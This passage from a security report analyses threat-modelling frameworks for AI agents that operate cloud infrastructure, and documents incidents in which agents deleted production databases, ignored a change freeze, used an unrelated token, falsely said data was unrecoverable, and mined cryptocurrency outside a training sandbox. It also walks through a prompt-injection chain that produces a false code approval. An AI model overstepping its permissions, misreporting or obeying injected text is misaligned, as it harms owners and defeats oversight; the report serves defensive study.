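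*Lateral movement* means using access to one part of a system to get into others. An attacker might break into the machine of an agent used only for testing and find that the agent's credential also opens the production agent's database. Giving testing and production separate roles and networks prevents this.

Huang lists privilege escalation as a cross-layer threat rather than as one of the six layer 4 threats, and describes it as an agent or attacker gaining unauthorized privileges in one layer and using them to reach others. That placement makes sense because escalation paths often run through several kinds of component. But an analyst who works only through the layer 4 list will consider intruders and malicious code, and never whether the agent's role is too broad.

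All six threats also involve an attack on the infrastructure that harms the agent. Huang writes much less about agents that operate infrastructure. The closest design pattern in the text is the "task-oriented agent", which typically calls other systems' APIs. The threat listed for it is that an attacker floods it with requests, and the remedy is rate limiting. Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7, where it means that someone has manipulated the agent.

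An agent with access to infrastructure APIs can bring about much the same harm as each layer 4 threat without an intruder:

| Threat at layer 4 | How an agent's own API calls could have a similar result |
|---|---|
| Compromised container images | The agent chooses an unvetted public image for a new service |
| Orchestration attacks | The agent creates a container that has access to the host machine |
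| Infrastructure-as-code manipulation | The agent adds a broad role to a file to make a failing deployment succeed |
| Denial of service | The agent deletes a server that other services depend on |
| Resource hijacking | The agent starts more servers than the task needs and leaves them running |
| Lateral movement | The agent finds a credential in one system and uses it in another |

Some of the defences also apply to AI agents. A program that rejects broad roles in infrastructure files will do so whether an attacker or an agent wrote the files. However, fixing flaws in Kubernetes does not stop an agent from doing something it has permission to do.

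### Privilege compromise in the OWASP guide

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, addressed permissions more directly in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, published in April 2025. The guide applies an existing OWASP catalogue of agent threats to systems in which several agents work together. The catalogue has 15 core threats, numbered T1 to T15, and T3 is "privilege compromise".

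An open project called agentic-threat-modeling has turned the guide and MAESTRO into a playbook with checklists and worked examples. Its *Threat Taxonomy* defines T3 as exploiting an agent's elevated permissions to take unauthorized actions. A system may be exposed to T3 if it has service accounts (identities for programs rather than people), cloud roles, or chains in which one authorization leads to another. The definition doesn't require a software flaw, but it does seem to require somebody who exploits the permissions, so an agent that deletes an idle server by mistake fits it poorly.

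Agentic-threat-modeling's *MAESTRO Layers* lists T3 as a main threat at both layer 4 and layer 6. The layer 4 questions cover which roles exist, whether the network is segmented, and whether each service account has only the permissions it should have. The layer 6 questions cover how decisions are made, including whether conflicting duties are split between different people or programs and whether authorization "propagate[s] end-to-end through the agent".

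That last question matters most when an agent has more access than its users. Suppose a junior engineer may not delete databases but can instruct an agent whose role may. If authorization carries through end to end, the control plane refuses the deletion because the engineer lacks permission. Otherwise, it checks only the agent's role and deletes the database. An analyst could find every role configured correctly at layer 4 and still miss this, because the agent may need permission to delete databases when a senior engineer asks.

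Neither set of questions directly covers which other roles an agent can assume. The playbook leaves that to its cross-layer analysis, which includes the question of whether someone can chain trust relationships to gain access. Agentic-threat-modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* tells the analyst to trace paths from low-trust to high-trust areas but, unlike graph tools for cloud roles, gives no method for computing them. It also assigns the confused deputy pattern to layers 3, 6 and 7, although "over-privileged IAM" is the first item on its checklist for layer 4. The analysis therefore covers the breadth of the deputy's role separately from the trick that exploits it.

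Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared the OWASP guide with research on multi-agent security and found that the guide did not cover "unsafe delegation escalation", in which an agent inherits permissions that nobody meant it to have. In their example, an agent assigned to check other agents' work starts carrying out tasks itself because it inherited permission to do so. The remedy is to grant each agent its permissions explicitly instead of passing on those of the agent that called it.

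### A deployment system with three agents

The playbook covers infrastructure most fully in agentic-threat-modeling's *Worked Example*, which analyses an invented company's deployment system. A review agent reads proposed code changes and approves or rejects them. An infrastructure agent runs Terraform to create servers and networks. A deployment agent tests the software, installs it in a trial environment called staging, and moves it to production, where customers use it. The agents communicate through a message queue, and a person must approve every production deployment.

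The analysis divides the system into five trust zones. The external zone, which includes the people who write code changes, is untrusted. The three agents and their queue form a medium-trust zone. The cloud's APIs, the secrets store and Terraform's records belong to a high-trust zone, as do the screens where people review changes. The production zone is rated critical.

Three crossings between zones are rated critical risks: outside code reaching the agents, agents calling the cloud's APIs, and agents changing production. Messages between agents are rated high, one step lower. That seems too low, since the review agent reads text from strangers and the deployment agent has production credentials. Putting both agents in the same medium-trust zone hides the boundary between them, which is the most important one in the system.

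#### The false approval

One of the example's attack chains crosses that boundary. An outsider submits a code change that contains a prompt injection, and the review agent approves the change despite its malicious code. The infrastructure agent receives the approval and prepares staging, where the deployment agent finds that the software works. A human reviewer then sees that the code review passed and staging is healthy, and approves the release. The deployment agent uses its own credentials to install the malicious code in production.

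Every permission check in this chain returns the correct result, but the deployment agent is a confused deputy acting for the outsider. The human approval adds little protection because one of the two facts the reviewer sees comes from the agent the outsider deceived, and the other shows only that the program runs.

One of several controls proposed in the example limits the review agent's output to a fixed format with a verdict and a comment, so that an injection can't make it call other tools. The injection can still cause a false approval, because "approve" is a valid verdict. Another control has each agent sign its messages. That would stop an attacker who gets into the queue from forging an approval, which is listed as a separate threat, but a deceived review agent would still sign its false verdict.

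Comparing the review agent's verdict with the results of static analysis (conventional programs that search code for known weaknesses) is more promising, because persuasive text in a comment doesn't change those results. These programs can still miss a well-hidden backdoor. More generally, the agent with the most privilege should have the most independent checks. In this example, the deployment agent would seek its own evidence about the code instead of relying on the review agent's message.

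Other controls are meant to make human approval more meaningful. The reviewer would have to view the planned infrastructure changes before the approval button became active, and would receive at most ten requests an hour. A second engineer would check a random 15% of approved deployments, so a given malicious deployment would have an 85% chance of escaping that check.

#### The network rule that nobody asked for

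A second chain begins without an attacker. While preparing a change, the infrastructure agent hallucinates an extra network rule that lets in outside traffic through an unusual port. The rule becomes part of a plan that gets approved, Terraform creates it, and the dashboard shows success.

The mistake lasts because Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the infrastructure it manages, and later deployments start from that record. The unwanted rule is now in the state, so Terraform treats it as intended and does not remove it. In the example, the rule goes unnoticed for weeks, until an attacker scans the network and finds the open port.

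Adding the new rule, like deleting the idle server, was outside the agent's task but within its permissions. The rule also gave outsiders access that the owner had not intended.

The example's defense against this is policy-as-code, in which a program checks each plan against written rules before Terraform carries it out. The control it describes rejects plans that exceed resource limits, which would stop an agent from ordering fifty servers but not from opening one port. The company would also need a rule that forbids outside access through any port not on a list. A further control requires a person to explicitly approve every plan that changes network rules, roles or public addresses, which focuses review on the few lines where a mistake is most dangerous.

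Another control in the example is to compare the running infrastructure with an approved baseline. This catches the bad rule only if the baseline doesn't come from the approved plans, which already contain the rule. A better control, listed under another threat, is a program that checks planned changes against the approved change request. A request to deploy a web service would not mention the extra port, so the program could flag it. Of all the controls in the example, this one comes closest to checking whether an action fits its task.

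The playbook lists 32 controls for the invented company. Five are in place, seven are partly in place and 20 don't exist yet. The company accepts the remaining risk from prompt injection and defers work on excessive infrastructure to the next quarter. These entries show how to record such decisions and are not data about real companies.

### Whether MAESTRO finds threats that other methods miss

Several research groups have used MAESTRO, but few have tested it against an alternative. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) adopted it for agents that use the web, arguing that older methods concentrate on attacks against the model itself. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied it to an agent that monitors a network. They carried out two of the attacks they had identified, overloading the agent with replayed traffic and altering its stored history, and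 both measurably slowed the system. They conclude that MAESTRO is viable in practice. Their experiment shows that the two threats were real, but an analyst using STRIDE might have found them too, since its categories include denial of service and tampering.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) made the best comparison so far in *Beyond the Mandate*, a study of a Google protocol that lets agents make payments. They catalogued 48 threats using MAESTRO, then analysed the same protocol with STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. STRIDE-GPT fully or partly identified 32 of the 48 threats.

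This is some evidence that MAESTRO helps, though the seven layers may not account for all of the difference. Aviv and colleagues also divided each payment into five phases and distinguished five ways to deploy the protocol, which would probably have improved a STRIDE analysis as well. The comparison is also between a careful human study and an automated tool. The 66.7% measures only how much of the MAESTRO catalogue STRIDE-GPT reproduced, not whether it found anything the catalogue lacks.

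The study offers even less evidence about layer 4. Eight of the 48 threats received a high risk score, and Aviv and colleagues built working demonstrations that covered all eight. They had assigned three of these threats to layer 3, two each to layers 1 and 6, one to layer 7, and none to layer 4. One demonstration does involve a confused deputy, but they assigned that weakness to layer 3. In it, a service that issues payment credentials can't identify which party is behind a tool call, so it responds to a competitor of the merchant.

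Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, built the framework into TITO, a program that scans source code for threats. In one agent with five tools, TITO found nine threats and connected them into a path from a user's message to commands on the host machine. Leath and Huang argue that STRIDE alone would not reveal such a path, but they don't report a STRIDE analysis of the same code. TITO covers only layers 1 to 3 because it reads source code, and they write that covering layer 4, where cloud roles and networks belong, will require scanning infrastructure-as-code files as well. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which presents a rival system for tracking threats to MCP, makes the broader criticism that MAESTRO, though useful for dividing up a design, doesn't detect threats automatically.

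*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic initiative, whose catalogue is the source of T3, came first with 65.3% coverage. The paper also states that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The threats came from a language model's analysis that experts then reviewed, so the score measures agreement with one particular list.

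#### How much depends on the analyst

Practitioners don't agree on which layer a threat belongs to. Bishop Fox applies MAESTRO to an agent that books flights and lists an over-privileged agent under layer 6, but later calls the agent's excessive access to an approval database a layer 4 issue. Leath and Huang sometimes use "layer 4" for an agent's tools and the systems those tools affect, which is broader than Huang's original description. Zambare and colleagues describe the seven layers but assign their threats to categories such as "Planning + Reasoning" and "Action", which aren't among those layers.

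The three-agent example has the same difficulty with infrastructure APIs. Its component table lists "cloud provider APIs" under both layer 4 and layer 7. The example applies T3 (privilege compromise) to leaked secrets and to an attack on Terraform's state, but not to the prompt injection that leads to the false approval or to the excessive infrastructure, even though both of these depend on the agents' permissions. A company that searched its threat model for "privilege compromise" would miss the two problems its agents are most likely to cause.

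An incomplete inventory is more serious than an inconsistent label, which does little harm if someone still fixes the problem. Agentic-threat-modeling also offers its playbook as an AI agent that guides users through the analysis and derives the threats itself, but users must first list the components, the connections between them and the trust zones. If they forget the pipeline that builds their software, the results will not include any path through it.

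Judgement also determines which threats receive attention. The playbook ranks defences by this formula:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) / cost

The implementation gap is how much of the defence is still missing. An analyst estimates all four values. If likelihood is scored from 1 to 4, changing a threat from "possible" (2) to "likely" (3) raises its priority by half, which can move it ahead of others. In the three-agent example, excessive infrastructure is rated as possible and careless human approvals as likely, but the company is invented, so there are no records to support either rating.

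Bishop Fox advises using STRIDE and MAESTRO together and judging a threat model by whether it improves the system. For cloud permissions, it would make sense to add a graph tool that computes which roles an agent can reach. MAESTRO can remind an analyst to ask about the agent's role, and the analyst can then use the tool to find the answer from the account's actual policies instead of estimating it.

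### Version 2 and its ten layers

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released *MAESTRO v2* for open peer review on 22 June 2026. It describes agents as acting "directly against production infrastructure" and compares a compromised agent to an insider with legitimate credentials and API access. This addresses much of what the 2025 text left out, because it treats the agent as an operator of infrastructure as well as a program that runs on it. The comparison is still about compromised agents, so it fits an attacker's injection better than an agent's own mistake.

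The new version has ten layers in three groups. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), a companion paper released on the same day, presents the architecture behind the layers. Version 2 also introduces a "Trust Control Plane", a central set of controls for matters such as identity, monitoring and safety. It is different from a cloud's control plane.

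Infrastructure is now in the first group, and the number 4 belongs to the group concerned with what agents do. The older numbering remains in use. OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities draws on the seven-layer version, and Aviv and colleagues still used seven layers in August 2026. Writers on agent security who call infrastructure "layer 4" mean the 2025 version.

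## July 2025 to April 2026: agents that misused access they already had

In incidents documented by April 2026, AI agents deleted three production databases, interrupted an AWS service and used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. No attacker is known to have steered any of these agents, and each used access that was already within its reach.

### One database for testing and live data

Replit is a platform where users describe software in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

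SaaStr explains that Replit's platform gave the agent direct access to live data during development, because the app used the same database for development and live data. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases. The agent ran destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only a written instruction to the agent. Replit had no setting to make the platform reject changes during a freeze.

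The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin later found that Replit's rollback function worked. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's introductory documentation, rollbacks covered database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit soon began giving apps separate development and production databases. According to its current documentation, development changes don't directly modify live data.

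When asked why it had deleted the data, the agent said it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for its actions whether or not it is true. The agent was also wrong about the rollback.

### A deleted environment at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system behind Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

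The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Employees told the newspaper that such changes normally required a second person's approval, but that nobody required it in this case.

Amazon blames a "misconfigured role" and says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and afterwards required peer review for production access.

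Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Authorization prompts and permissions are separate controls. A broad role explains why the control plane accepted the deletion, but not why no one stopped the agent. That may be because engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", as a senior AWS employee told the newspaper.

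The two sides also disagree about a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool. In its statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times quotes the company as blaming user error "in both instances" and saying that the other incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon may therefore be denying that the incident affected AWS, not that it happened.

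### A course platform deleted through Terraform

Alexey Grigorev runs a platform for DataTalks.Club's online courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, and the agent ended up deleting the course platform. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev had put both sites under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, against Claude's advice to keep them separate. He had also just changed computers and left Terraform's state file, its record of existing infrastructure, on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run.

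Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice.

When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates individually, it proposed using Terraform to destroy them, since Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. But the record now described the production system, so Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform.

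The agent used Grigorev's AWS access, which allowed all of these deletions. He had not turned on deletion protection for the database, and Terraform ran without a separate confirmation. The deletion also removed the automatic backups of two and a half years of coursework. AWS support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

If the agent had asked for Grigorev's approval, the database might still have been lost, because he had made the same mistake as the agent about what Terraform would delete. Showing him a list of the affected resources would have been more likely to prevent this, since such a list had alerted him earlier that evening. He now reviews every plan, runs the commands himself, and keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

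### A token made for domain names

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this, it searched for a credential and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove domain names.

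The token in fact gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single API call, which Crane says took nine seconds. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like Replit's agent, it gave this explanation after the event, but the explanation is consistent with the task it was doing.

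Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API path the agent used deleted data immediately. After the call, the backups also appeared to be gone. Crane first restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The missing data was still in Railway's off-site disaster backups. Both companies confirmed the recovery to Leib (2026) for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact, though Crane had already waited more than 30 hours for an answer. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

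Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

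Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected production. But PocketOS needed a token for changing domain names, and Railway describes no ordinary token limited to that operation. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment might still have let the agent delete the production database.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The remaining case arose during a model's training rather than in everyday use. Alibaba's researchers trained ROME, a model for agents, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from its successful attempts. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, says the agent was meant to work on these tasks inside a sandbox.

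Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. It then compared the alert times with its training logs and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

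In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely. Firewalls often block incoming connections but permit outgoing ones, so a connection opened from inside can get past them. The agent also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its cost.

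The paper's account of these events mentions no stolen credential. The agent's ability to run programs, use the processors and send traffic out of the machine was enough for what it did. Stricter limits on outbound traffic could have stopped the outside connection. The firewall triggered an alert, whereas Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane had no comparable warning before they lost their data.

The matching times are good evidence that the agent's own tool calls produced the traffic, but they don't show why it made those calls. *Let It Flow* says that no task prompt asked for mining or outside connections. It describes the calls as "instrumental side effects" of training, which would mean they helped the agent towards some goal, but mining does not obviously help finish a programming task.

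### Which cases were privilege escalation

If privilege escalation is measured against the task, as Ji and colleagues propose, all five agents probably escalated their privileges. The older meanings of the term are more useful for distinguishing the cases.

| Case | Privilege | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Excess privilege, no escalation | A mistake, and disregard of an explicit limit |
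| AWS and Kiro | Excess privilege, no escalation | Unclear, either a mistake or too drastic a solution |
| DataTalks.Club | Excess privilege, no escalation | A mistake |
| PocketOS | Escalation through combined permissions | A mistake, and a goal pursued beyond the agent's authority |
| ROME | Excess privilege, with possible attempts at escalation | Unknown, but no sign of an attacker |

In the Replit, AWS and DataTalks.Club cases, the agents already had permission to delete what they deleted, so no tool that searches for escalation paths would have reported a problem.

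The Replit agent's mistaken belief that the database was empty does not fully explain its behaviour, because Lemkin's freeze prohibited it from changing even an empty database. At DataTalks.Club, by contrast, the deletion would have been within the task if the state file had listed only duplicates.

The PocketOS case is different because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the job. The agent could read files and send requests to the internet. Neither permission alone gave it control of the Railway account, but together they did, because one of the files contained the token. Crane never intended the agent to have that control, though one could argue that it had it all along because the token was within its reach. Crane also did not know that even the token's rightful users could delete volumes.

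ROME is harder to classify. *Let It Flow* says the agent violated an "assumed execution boundary". If the boundary was only assumed, no control enforced it, and the agent's use of the processors was misuse of access it already had. Its probing of the internal network could have led to escalation if it had found a way into another machine.

None of the five agents is known to have exploited a software flaw. In July 2025, however, an attacker exploited a flaw to tamper with the coding extension for Amazon Q, an AI assistant. AWS (2025) says the attacker extracted an access token from an automated build service. The token's excessive permissions let the attacker insert malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the extension, which AWS then released.

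This was classic privilege escalation, but a human carried it out. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error. The incident is therefore not evidence of what an agent does with its access.

### Access-control error or agent failure

Amazon said the Kiro outage was an ordinary access-control error that could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

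The repairs in the other cases support part of this argument. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed deletions and Grigorev turned on deletion protection. Each of these measures would also protect a database from a careless person. Grigorev, who has no AI product to defend, writes that the incident was his fault. Of these incidents, his could most easily have happened without an agent, since an engineer working late might well have used the wrong state file.

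A person could have made the same error, but that doesn't show that people would make it as often as agents. Gizmodo answers Amazon by saying that a person could have done it, but an agent did. However, one outage doesn't show how often agents make such errors. A fair comparison would count destructive errors by people and by agents who had the same permissions and did similar work. The five cases can't provide that, because they became public only after something had gone wrong, and deployments without incidents don't get post-mortems.

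The Decoder argues that Amazon's explanation fits poorly with its decision to add peer review only after the incident. This objection is weak, because a company that found an error in its access controls would naturally tighten them. The employees' claim that people normally needed a second approval is a stronger objection. If it is right, the agent's work bypassed a check that Amazon already applied to its engineers, and the same change made by hand would have been less likely to go through.

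Documents from Amazon's retail business also seem to conflict with the company's position. In March 2026 the business called a meeting about a series of outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed among the contributing factors new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes suggests that somebody at Amazon thought these changes carried a distinct risk.

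Nolan (2026), citing CNBC, adds in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the document's reference to AI disappeared before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. These outages involved software changes people had made with AI's help, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that call infrastructure APIs themselves.

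Railway makes the fullest case for treating agents differently from people. It had an incentive to blame the agent, but it also admitted faults in its own API. Abdelwahab argues that agents work faster than people, take more steps, understand their instructions less well, and may not know that a particular volume keeps a business running. Abdelwahab adds that agents tend to carry on after a mistake, whereas people tend to stop and ask for help.

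The agents' speed mattered less than dramatic accounts suggest, and less than the number of steps they took without anyone following them closely. A person with the same token could have deleted the PocketOS volume just as quickly, because it took only one call. Grigorev was at his computer and had already stopped one bad run, but he missed the moment when the agent replaced the state file.

There is better evidence that agents are unpredictable. A developer told eleven times by a client to change nothing would probably have left the database alone. An engineer with a credential problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files, take a token meant for domain names and use it to delete a storage volume. ROME's mining is even stranger, because employers trust engineers with expensive processors partly on the grounds that they could be fired for mining on them, and that threat doesn't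 deter an agent.

Alibaba's researchers therefore treated both the model's behaviour and its environment as part of the problem, and assembled examples of safe and unsafe conduct for evaluating and training agents. Such training may make an agent less likely to misuse its access, but PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules and still lost its database. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

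So the critics favor a remedy close to Amazon's, but they explain the risk differently. The PocketOS token had dangerously broad permissions from the start. It did no harm while people used it only to change domain names, and nobody had reason to find out what else it could do until an agent tried. Crane told Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

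## November 2025 to April 2026: excessive default permissions on agent platforms

PocketOS created the dangerous token itself. On a managed agent platform, where a cloud provider runs the agent for a customer, setup software often chooses the agent's permissions instead, and the customer may never read them. Between November 2025 and April 2026, researchers at two security companies reported how much access these default permissions gave agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

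### What the setup software creates

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Developers could deploy to it with a command-line program called the starter toolkit. AWS's *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* tells them to configure the agent with the default values and let the toolkit create the rest.

The toolkit can create an agent's runtime, memory store, image repository and execution role in one run. The runtime is where the agent's code runs, the memory store keeps its conversations and what it has learned from them, and the image repository stores its container image. The toolkit creates the execution role if the developer doesn't name an existing one, according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*.

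The toolkit has to write this role before the agent has done any work, so it can't observe which API calls the agent needs. If the role is too narrow, the agent soon fails with an error the developer sees, whereas an overly broad role causes no errors. Setup software meant to get new users running quickly therefore tends to grant too many permissions.

Finding the minimum permissions also takes a lot of work, even for AWS. AWS's *Deployment roles* describes how the company narrowed the permissions for installing one sample application. Its engineers read the code, then found 36 more necessary actions in the activity logs. They needed seven rounds of deployment to get the policies right.

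### The default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit

*Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines the role that the toolkit generated. The role's policy used wildcards for four kinds of resource, so each permission covered the whole AWS account instead of one agent's own resources. The paper calls this "Agent God Mode".

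| Resource | What the default role allowed an agent to do |
|---|---|
| Memory stores | Read and change the memory of every agent in the account |
| Container images | Download every image in the account, including those of unrelated programs |
| Code interpreters | Run code in every interpreter in the account |
| Runtimes | Send requests to every other agent in the account |

The first two permissions are more dangerous when combined. To read another agent's memory, an agent must know the memory store's identifier, which ends in a random string that is hard to guess. But Unit 42 downloaded another agent's container image and found the identifier in one of its files. The default role then allowed access to the other agent's conversations, both to read them and to add false entries. A false entry could later mislead the other agent much as a prompt injection would.

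An administrator can limit the role to the agent's own memory store and image repository. Hiding the identifier better would be a poor remedy because it was never meant to work as a password.

#### Interpreters with stronger roles

A code interpreter is a separate environment where an agent can run code it writes during a task. Customers can create their own interpreters and give each one an execution role. Code an agent sends to one of these interpreters runs with that role's permissions rather than the agent's.

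Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* had described this path after the service's preview release in July 2025. Sonrai found no credentials in AWS's ready-made interpreter, but a custom interpreter had the credentials of its assigned role. Sonrai concluded that anyone with permission to invoke a custom interpreter can "effectively assume" its role.

Suppose a company has an agent that answers questions about opening hours. The finance department then creates an interpreter whose role can read invoices. If the agent has the toolkit's default role, it can run code in the new interpreter and read the invoices. Nobody has edited the agent's role, and its policy doesn't mention invoices.

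In the permission graph, this is an edge from the agent's role to the interpreter's role. The wildcard creates such an edge for every pair of agent and interpreter. If an account has ten agents with the default role and four interpreters with roles of their own, there are 10 × 4 = 40 edges. If each agent needs only one interpreter, ten edges would be enough. The wildcard also covers interpreters that don't exist yet, so creating a fifth one with a highly privileged role would immediately raise the effective privilege of all ten agents.

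The permission to invoke other agents adds 10 × 9 = 90 edges, but these are weaker. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so the caller can use everything the interpreter's role allows, whereas an agent receives a request in words and may refuse it or lack a suitable tool. The caller gains only what it can persuade the stronger agent to do, which makes that agent a possible confused deputy.

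These paths were also hard to monitor. Sonrai Security notes that AWS's activity log recorded interpreter invocations only if the customer turned that on and paid for the storage. At the time, AgentCore did not support resource-based policies, which list on the resource itself who may use it, so the finance department could not have blocked other teams' agents in its interpreter's own settings. The company would have needed an organization-wide rule, which an ordinary developer can't set.

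#### How much the demonstration proves

Unit 42 demonstrated the image download and the recovery of the memory identifier. It based its conclusions about interpreters and other agents on the policy text, though Sonrai's test supports the conclusion about interpreters. The attack also requires the attacker to already control an agent, and Unit 42 does not estimate how often an outsider could gain that control.

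"God Mode" is an exaggeration in one respect, because the role did not make an agent the administrator of the AWS account. In an account with a single agent and no custom interpreters, the most serious unnecessary permission would be access to other programs' container images, which can contain source code and secrets. The danger grows with the number of agents and with the permissions of the interpreters' roles.

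### AWS's answer, and the difference between toolkit and service

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December, and gave clarifications on 28 January 2026. It then added a warning to its documentation. In the 2026 wording, the generated policies "are designed for development and testing purposes" and are not suitable for production.

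AWS's security team told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles don't follow least privilege and that customers should never run production systems with them.

Both texts concern roles that setup software creates, not the AgentCore service itself. The default role is an ordinary role in the customer's account, so the customer can edit it or give AgentCore a different one from the start. A carefully written role has none of the four wildcard permissions. AgentCore runs each user session in its own microVM, but Unit 42 did not need to break the isolation between agents. The requests for other agents' images and memory went through the control plane, which approved them because the role allowed them.

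The choice of role matters more because AgentCore delivers the role's credentials through a metadata service. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor" inside the virtual machine can obtain them. Limiting the agent to a few harmless tools therefore doesn't make a broad role safe if one of those tools can be made to run code or fetch an internal address.

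AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* gives a rule for choosing the role. It should have no more privileges than anyone who can invoke the agent. In the notation of the permission graph, with v as the execution role, this means that for every caller c

P(v) ⊆ P(c)

A caller gains no privileges by invoking an agent v that meets this condition, unless v can itself reach a stronger role. The check should therefore use the effective privilege E(v) rather than P(v). Interpreters can almost never meet the condition, because the toolkit's wildcards let every agent with the default role invoke them. In the example, the finance interpreter would be acceptable only if the agent for opening hours could already read invoices.

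The rule doesn't suit every agent. A hotel may want guests to check their bookings through an agent because guests have no access to the booking database. The agent's role then needs permissions that its callers lack, and the hotel needs another control to ensure each guest sees only their own booking.

AWS responded differently to another flaw in the same toolkit. In March 2026 it announced that older versions failed to verify who owned a storage location used while building an agent, so an outsider might have been able to insert code that would later run in AgentCore. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) gives the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and names 0.1.13 as the toolkit version that fixes it.

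Companies use such entries to find outdated software automatically. The default role had no entry and no fixed version, so customers had to read the documentation to learn about it. The two weaknesses are worse together because code inserted through the build flaw could have used whatever role the toolkit had given the agent.

### Google's service agents

Google's comparable platform is Vertex AI Agent Engine, which Google now calls Agent Runtime. By default, agents there ran as a service agent rather than under a role in the customer's own name. A service agent is an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources.

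The agents in a project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources) shared this identity. Google's setup instructions, copied in blevinscm's *Set up the environment*, tell developers to give the service agent additional roles if a deployed agent needs more access. The other agents that run under the service agent then get those roles too.

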